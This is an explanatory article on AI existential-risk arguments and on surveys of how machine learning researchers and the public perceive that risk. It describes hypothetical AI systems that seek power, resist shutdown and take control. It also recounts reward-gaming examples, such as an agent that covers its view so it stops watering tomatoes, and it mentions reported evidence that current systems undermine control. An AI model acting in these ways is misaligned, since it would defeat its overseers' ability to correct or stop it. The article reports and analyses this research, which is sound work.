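# How Perceptions of AI Existential Risk Affect Machine Learning Research and Teaching

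## The claim, the researchers and the steps from belief to work

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over the future. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data, disagree sharply about how likely it is. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Field (2025) cites both in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to show how far apart prominent researchers are. The term "machine learning researcher" covers anyone who publishes or works in the field, though some surveys include only authors at leading conferences and others also include graduate students.

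### The argument

The case for worry does not need machines that become conscious or hate people. A system's "goal", in this context, is whatever result its plans and actions tend to bring about. In outline the argument runs:

1. Developers will be able to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans. They will have strong reasons to do so.
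2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what people intend, and developers will find the difference hard to detect or remove.
3. Power over people and resources would help to achieve many such goals, so some of the systems will seek it.
4. People will not correct the problem in time, and humanity as a whole will lose control.
5. Humanity will never recover from that loss, which may end in extinction.

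Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a version in six premises, with a separate premise for the incentive to build such systems. The argument doesn't need a date, but Carlsmith set 2070 as the deadline for the whole sequence, mainly so that readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Later writers have often started from this version. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises in plainer terms, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises Carlsmith's version, treating it as a leading formulation.

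Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 17 percent. At 90 percent each, the result is 59 percent. Two people can therefore agree that every step is more likely than not and still give the conclusion very different probabilities. Carlsmith put the probability at about 5 percent in April 2021 and more than 10 percent by May 2022, and described the estimate as subjective and highly unstable.

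The premise about power separates this argument from worries about ordinary accidents. Carlsmith points out that contamination from a wrecked nuclear plant, though hard to clean up, does not work against the people cleaning it up. A capable AI system might work against people trying to undo the harm it caused if its goal conflicted with theirs.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reach a similar conclusion while deliberately not assuming a single superhuman agent that pursues a goal. They start from the narrow range of conditions that human life needs, such as oxygen, liquid water, food and a tolerable temperature. Machines need few of these, so a technology that changed the Earth on a large scale, and that nobody could stop, might make it unlivable for people as a side effect. Many interacting systems could do this as well as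 one. A researcher may therefore reject the premise about power and still worry about existential risk.

The usual term in policy documents is "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, uses it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies it both to systems actively undermining control and to people passively giving it up.

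### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the usual definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which applies the term to anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Examples include an asteroid large enough to kill everyone and a world in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them.

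A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, which need not be permanent or threaten the species. The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a catastrophe, yet it barely shows on a graph of world population. Bostrom separates catastrophic from existential risks with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit saw a greater difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. He thought most people would disagree. The distinction matters when reading surveys such as Field's. Its title refers to existential risk, but one of the main questionnaire items is about "catastrophic risks", and a person can agree with that item while thinking extinction impossible.

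Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail because the reward is wrong. In an example Thorstad retells, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. An agent trained to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests in settings where keys were plentiful. Misalignment comes in degrees, and most of them are harmless. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which would be misaligned but would threaten nobody. The existential-risk argument requires far more serious misalignment.

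Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. For example, a program that proves theorems and one that sells shoes would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Thorstad separates two ideas that Bostrom's wording combines: that certain means would help with many goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help most people with most of what they want, but few people rob banks to get it. Humanity would lose control only if AI systems pursued power much further than most people pursue money, and whether they would is one of the main points in dispute.

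AI safety research aims mainly to reduce risks from AI systems, not to make them more capable. One example is an experiment that tests whether a model interferes with its own shutdown. The *Singapore Consensus* lists shutdown resistance among the behaviours that researchers can track as early signs of danger. Much safety research has no direct connection with extinction. Critch and Krueger give the example of self-driving cars, which endanger individual lives but not the human species. A method that makes such cars safer might also work on far more powerful systems, or it might fail there and leave its users with false confidence. The number of safety papers is therefore a poor measure of how many people believe in existential risk.

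### From hearing to teaching

A researcher can accept the whole argument without changing their research or teaching. Six steps lead from perception to practice: hearing of the argument, understanding it, finding it plausible, giving it priority, working on it and teaching it. Ruth, a hypothetical assistant professor who builds speech-recognition systems, could stop at any of these steps.

In the first case, she has heard only that some well-known colleagues fear extinction. She takes them to mean that computers will become conscious and resent their makers, and she finds this silly. If she gives her opinion in a survey, she will reject an argument that those colleagues do not make.

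After reading Carlsmith, she can explain the tomato-watering agent to a student and say why a system might resist shutdown. But she still finds the argument implausible, because she expects engineers to find and fix such faults long before anyone loses control, as they have with the products she knows.

Or Ruth finds the risk plausible, say at 5 percent within her lifetime, but does not act on it. Speech recognisers already fail people with strong accents, and she thinks that problem is more pressing. She also doubts that anyone can do useful work on systems that do not yet exist. To give the risk priority, she would need a view on what matters and on what research can achieve, as well as a probability. Bostrom offers one view of what matters. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there could be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length.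 Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or a hundred million lives, in expectation. Ruth may reject this calculation because she gives no weight to people who do not exist yet. She could still give the risk high priority, since a 5 percent chance that everyone now alive will die is an expected loss of about 400 million people.

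Suppose she holds that conviction too. She signs open letters and favours more public money for safety research. But her own research stays the same, because her grant is for speech recognition, her students need papers that speech conferences will accept, and she cannot name a safety experiment that her group could start now.

Suppose, finally, that she finds the experiment and moves half her group onto it. Her introductory course may still spend the same twelve weeks on regression and neural networks, and her students will not study safety in it until she rewrites the syllabus.

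Uptake is the degree to which researchers act on an argument when they choose problems, publish, fund, hire or teach. Ruth acts on the argument only in the last two cases, although she would sound worried in several of the others.

People do not always take these steps in order. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 63 percent had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many seem to have agreed without knowing a central part of the case, perhaps because they had other dangers in mind. A person's work is also weak evidence of their beliefs, since an engineer may work on alignment because customers want obedient software, and a lecturer may teach an argument they reject.

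### Why researchers' opinions matter

Machine learning researchers choose which problems to work on. Outsiders can fund or demand safety research, but few can carry it out. Critch and Krueger argue that the danger of a powerful technology depends partly on how much effort researchers put into constraining it. If they are right, a widespread belief that the risk is negligible could increase it. Field adds that undue alarm is also harmful because it leads to missed opportunities.

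Researchers also review each other's papers, and a reviewer who doesn't consider a subject serious can help keep it out of a conference. Reviewers can also make researchers address a subject. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers require every paper to discuss the plausible negative effects of the work as well as its benefits. Critch and Krueger quoted the proposal two years later because they thought computer scientists still did not normally write about the harm their research might do.

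Governments ask the same people for advice. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under a mandate from the nations that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, England. More than 100 AI experts contributed. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

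Researchers also train students, who will later choose problems and review papers themselves. None of this makes a researcher's opinion about extinction correct. A researcher can be skilled at building today's systems without knowing the safety literature, as Field's figures on unfamiliar terms suggest.

### The idea's standing since 1951

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines supplanting humans in 1863, and the playwright Karel Čapek did so in 1920, according to *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI. Scientists took up the idea after the Second World War. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that a machine might act too fast for its operators to intervene, and complained that many people "pooh-poohed"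 such dangers. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. He found it curious that people so seldom raised the problem of controlling such machines outside science fiction.

These remained the remarks of a few individuals. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) traces the idea's slow growth over the following decades. In 1970 Good called for an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The roboticist Hans Moravec returned to the theme in 1988, and the novelist Vernor Vinge did so in 1993. A small nonprofit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in 2000 and later began working on the problem full time.

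The subject moved closer to mainstream machine learning in the 2010s. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In January 2015 dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and in 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described several problems in a form that machine learning researchers could work on. Explicit talk of extinction remained rare in technical work. In June 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and they judged that year's systems too limited to pose such a risk.

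Public attention rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months. In May, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By the end of that year, Britain and the United States had each set up an AI safety institute. Legislators then began to address the risk in law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control.

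By August 2026 the *Singapore Consensus* treated loss of control as an ordinary research topic, and cited evidence that existing systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly". In June, Thorstad argued that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not support the conclusion that AI systems would disempower humanity.

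## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Surveys of AI researchers have produced opposite headlines about existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounted how news stories in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. A University College London team later found that only 3 percent of the researchers it questioned worried most about existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, called this result "a clear corrective to the media hype".

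Both figures are accurate. The 5 percent is the median probability that respondents gave in one survey, while the 3 percent is the share of respondents in another who named a particular worry. Most researchers surveyed also want society to give AI safety research more priority.

Suppose Ruth, the speech-recognition researcher from the previous section, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 percent. When asked what worries her most, she names voice cloning, because criminals already use it to rob people. She also wants more safety research, which for her includes work on detecting cloned voices. Her three answers are consistent, but a journalist who saw only the first would count her among those alarmed about extinction, while one who saw only the second would count her among the 97 percent who worry most about something else.

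### The probability of an extremely bad outcome

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The famous 5 percent figure comes from the October 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They offered each person $50, and 2,778 took part, about 15 percent of those they reached. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to random subsets of respondents.

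Almost all respondents answered a question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. The term means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines will exist at some point, respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

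Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows the results alongside those of the general question.

| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
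| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate was 10 percent for extinction from loss of control of AI and 5 percent for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Much of the gap arises because respondents favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent as soon as half of them give 10 or more. The share who did so was 51 percent for loss of control and 47 percent for AI in general, and chance alone would produce a difference that large between two random groups of this size about one time in ten. However, the two medians were the same in 2022, so mentioning a cause may really raise people's estimates.

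All these questions cover more than extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team included disempowerment because it cared about any scenario that would effectively end humanity. She concedes that the answers therefore do not show how likely researchers think extinction is. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. The headlines about AI "wiping out humanity" were narrower than the questions, which come close to the usual definition of existential risk.

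The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the fourteen months between the last two surveys, the date by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, while their mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent. Researchers as a group did not become more pessimistic when they came to expect AI sooner, so the rapid progress since 2023 does not prove that their estimates have risen.

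### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) did not use probabilities in their survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They collected 43,325 papers posted to the preprint repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 under the headings of AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from the papers' 165,226 authors, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They defined AI researchers more broadly than AI Impacts did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the respondents said that their job mostly involved AI.

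The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found the results unhelpful. Karanam, the main coder, then helped to sort the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. These are some of the results:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
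| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4 percent for existential risk amounts to about 126 people. Even the most common worry came from only about 394, because coders divided the answers among about fifty categories.

The result also depends on how the coders separated the categories. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and more general. The coders counted this under disempowerment rather than existential risk, although permanent disempowerment is an existential risk by Bostrom's definition. O'Donovan and colleagues combine four other categories, all about the use of AI, such as misuse and overuse, and report that nearly a quarter of answers fell into at least one. Existential risk,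 alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to 8.4 percent, or 12 percent with two vaguer categories, "advanced AI" and "safety". Since one answer could fall into several categories, the share that fell into at least one of these five is between 4 and 12 percent. Even at 12 percent, about seven in eight researchers named something else. Karanam also writes that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

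Researchers' main worries varied with how far they expected AI to progress. The London team asked whether artificial general intelligence, which it left undefined, was inevitable, and 51 percent agreed. Of those who agreed, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of the others, who have little reason to fear losing control of AI if they expect it to remain a limited tool. Hype was the main worry for 10 percent of the others, compared with 2 percent of those who agreed.

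An open question has the important advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents, but it reveals only what comes to mind first. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance and thinks mass unemployment is almost certain may well write "jobs". The 3.4 percent therefore doesn't measure how many researchers take existential risk seriously.

The AI Impacts survey also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 79 percent said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The respondents' median probability for disaster was 5 percent, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by strength of concern, well below misinformation. Grace and colleagues point out that "concern"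 may reflect how likely a scenario is, how disastrous it would be, or both, and that their data can't separate the two.

### Support for safety research

AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with now. The share of respondents who wanted it prioritised more rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. The rise since 2016 is far too large to be due to chance, even though only 167 people answered that year. The two-point increase from 2022 to 2023 is well within the margin of error.

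The question measures support for a change from the current level of safety research, and that level changes over time. Someone who wanted more safety research in 2016, and got it, might have answered "about the same" in 2023. The share wanting more rose anyway, which suggests that the amount of safety research researchers wanted grew faster than the field did, or at least faster than they thought it had.

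This support is weak evidence of concern about extinction, because the question covered work on any kind of risk from AI. Respondents could tick "more" whether they worried about discriminatory hiring software or human extinction. In 2023 half of the respondents saw an additional example about bias in AI, which made no difference to their answers. In the same survey, most respondents considered the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument about misaligned goals important, but did not generally think the problem was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

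### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the AI Impacts questions in 2023 and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

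That assumption appears in the general question about the long run, but not in the three about extinction. A respondent who thought machines would never do every human task could answer zero to those three. The medians for the three were still no lower than the median for the general question, so the assumption can't be the main source of the 5 percent.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues share some of this caution. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, but they still consider them one useful piece of evidence. Dietterich would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit in turn.

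Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, or what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He thought such vague ideas were dangerous because they draw attention away from more urgent problems. One of the three extinction questions does give a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, but not the other details. Respondents may therefore have had very different events in mind when they gave the same number.

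O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They add that this approach reveals little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. These last two criticisms go too far, because AI Impacts published the full spread of answers as well as the medians, asked about eleven scenarios ranging from inequality to loneliness, and let respondents add their own. But O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a probability estimate doesn't show whether the respondent would have raised the subject unprompted.

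AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking anyway. The first is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would reassure the public if it were true, so the claim is worth checking. The second is that governments have to guess at a technology's harms whether they regulate it or leave it alone. The first reason is stronger. About a thousand published researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, which refutes the claim that nobody in the field is worried, even if they are poor forecasters. The second reason supports making rough estimates, but it does not show that 5 percent is a better estimate than 1 or 20 percent.

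Critics have also noted that Open Philanthropy, which has backed campaigns about existential risk, helped fund the survey. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please funders, and that much of the money was spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Grace also says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example.

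### Who answered, and who did not

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Both surveys are open to it, because most of the researchers whom they invited never replied. A response rate also depends on what one counts:

| | AI Impacts, October 2023 | London, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
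| Completed | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace gives it as 4 percent, which counts only the answers that the team analysed. Both figures are fair, but the 15 percent for AI Impacts should be compared with the second, which is 4.3 percent before rounding. AI Impacts kept everyone who had answered at least one question, so its analysis included more people than completed the survey. O'Donovan's team dropped a fifth of its completed surveys, keeping only those in which the respondent had clicked "yes" on a consent form.

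The comparison slightly favors AI Impacts because its response rate excludes 1,607 addresses from which its emails bounced. Including them lowers the rate to 13.8 percent. The London figure uses the whole mailing list of 99,516 people, some of whom may never have received an invitation.

Grace criticises the London team for reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. The team offered no payment, while AI Impacts found in a small 2023 test that payment raised the response rate considerably. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Their work is still useful for showing the range of worries, but less useful for measuring exactly how common each one is.

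Some critics of AI Impacts have suggested that sceptical respondents gave up when they saw questions about extinction, leaving only the worried. Grace answers with a worst case, in which the roughly 5 percent who did not finish the survey were the people least concerned about AI. If 1,000 people began the survey, the true median is the 500th person's answer, counting up from the least concerned. With the bottom 50 gone, that person is 450th of 950, at about the 47th percentile of the recorded answers. If a further 5 percent skipped the extinction question, and they too were the least concerned of those who remained, the person in the true middle would be about 402nd of 902, near the 45th percentile. The recorded answers at both of these points are still 5 percent, so drop-outs can't have produced the result.

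The bound covers only people who began the survey, and about 85 percent of those invited gave no answers. For the median among all invited researchers to be at least 5 percent, half of them must give extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent or more. Among respondents, 58 percent did. Respondents were 15 percent of those invited, so they contribute 0.15 × 58, or 8.7, of the 50 percentage points needed. The other 41.3 points must come from the 85 percent who did not answer, so about 49 percent of them (41.3 ÷ 85) would have to hold the same opinion. If the share holding it were about ten points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the median would fall below 5 percent, though worry would still not be rare.

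AI Impacts took some care to keep opinions about extinction from affecting who answered its survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have decided whether to take part on the basis of those opinions. The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that people in industry, women and highly cited researchers were all less likely to answer. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had guessed that senior people would be less likely to respond. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. But seniority made little difference to the estimates of extremely bad outcomes. People who had studied in Asia also answered less often, and those who did answer tended to give higher probabilities of extinction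 or disempowerment, so their under-representation would have lowered the overall figure.

Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish there might well have answered differently, and even a 100% response rate would not have included them.

Grace's best evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impact of machines smarter than people. Only 10 percent answered "a great deal", and among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was again 5 percent. People who reject the whole question may still have stayed away, as Dietterich did. In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a chance to explain why they had not taken part. Only twelve did so, and two of them wanted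 to prevent consequences that they expected from this kind of research. Grace thinks that such people are probably few, but twelve answers are not enough to establish that.

### How wording changes small probabilities

The AI Impacts survey shows a large framing effect, which is a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a combined forecast of an even chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of about seventy years, though the two sets of questions also differed in their instructions and in what came before them. The form of the answer also affected the task forecast.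 Respondents who named a year for a given probability expected machines to reach the task milestone in 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34.

The most dramatic example, which people often cite against the 5 percent figure, comes from a survey of the public. Its primary source is *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and alongside it surveyed 912 members of the public. Williams, in a post written with the institute, describes the survey respondents as college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. They were not AI researchers and did not take part in the tournament.

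These graduates first gave the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, as a percentage. The median was 5 percent. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

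The institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples at once, so the result does not show which mattered. Someone who has just read the newborn president example may pick a number of that size for anything that seems far-fetched, while someone asked for a percentage may think only of whole numbers from 1 to 100. The second answer is not obviously closer to what people believe. The experiment shows that many of these graduates had no settled probability in mind.

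It is less clear whether the same is true of AI researchers, and Grace doubts it. A researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole-number percentage would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they all meant something tiny. These are good reasons to think researchers did not mean a minuscule number and write a larger one, but they do less to rule out that a different question would have led them to a different opinion.

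Grace also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. If the 5 percent figure came from a lack of careful thought, we would expect these respondents to give lower ones. But people who find the danger plausible have more reason to think about it, so the pattern may be weak evidence about the effect of thinking. Field's survey offers more direct evidence because it asked experts about particular arguments.

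The institute has since had a problem with wording in a survey of experts. In 2025 it asked a panel to predict what percentage of its members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticized the institute for first presenting this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The two are different quantities, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote is not a 55 percent chance of victory. The institute corrected its report that December. In the same discussion, one of the report's co-authors distinguished the difficulty of eliciting very small probabilities from ordinary framing effects, and said that the panel's surveys would test the effects of both framing and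 the setting in which people answer.

### Earlier and later surveys

Other surveys of researchers have produced different results, even with similar questions. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 2 percent, according to Grace and colleagues' review of earlier work. That is less than half the median AI Impacts found in both 2016 and 2022 among researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The outcomes were worded almost identically, so the difference gives some idea of how much such medians can vary between surveys.

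In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the field that produced language models. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 64 percent disagreed. The question was not about extinction. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population, about 5 percent, answered, and they did so before ChatGPT was released.

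The 2022 tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters, who forecast for a living or as a serious hobby. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The experts were not a random sample. Forty-two percent of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 predictions whose outcomes were by then known and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, though skill at predicting the next three years may be a poor guide to skill at predicting the rest of the century.

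O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two surveys from 2025, neither of which asked for the probability of extinction. In one, 76 percent of 475 AAAI members thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In the other, Luye Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits, and the largest group, 41 percent, expected both to be high. These scientists resemble the optimists in the AI Impacts survey who still allowed for disaster.

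The 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey would help to show how opinions have changed, but its results appear to be unpublished. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. The FAQ still lists them as coming. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 as its measure of what researchers think. It reported the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the same question. Their median was 10 percent and they varied far less than people's answers, but they don't show whether researchers' views have changed.

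*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. The questions differ, and the respondents may too, but the newer result is consistent with the field having become more cautious. It does not show how likely these researchers think extinction is, since a person might want to slow AI down to protect jobs, security or elections.

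## What the public thinks, and what researchers make of it

When pollsters ask, most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll, which telephones randomly generated numbers, asked US adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac published the results on 30 September, after warnings about rogue AI agents had revived the debate over safety.

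Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the total of 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That doesn't quite follow, because the question was about concern over something that "could potentially" happen. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly answer "somewhat concerned" because the loss would be so great. Fewer people agree when they are asked to judge how likely the risk is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27 percent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

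The polling company YouGov asks whether people are concerned that AI will end the human race, a blunter question than Quinnipiac's. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45 and then 44 percent. In March 2026 YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any technology, and 41 percent were concerned. That is far less concern than Quinnipiac found, even though YouGov's question covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. The difference may be because YouGov's "will cause" is a stronger claim than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten", because six months of news came between the polls, or because the two companies find their respondents differently.

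People sign up for YouGov's panel themselves, and Roser left all such polls out of a comparison of American surveys because the method can produce large errors. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed. YouGov's figures are therefore more useful for tracking how opinion changes than for estimating how many people hold a view.

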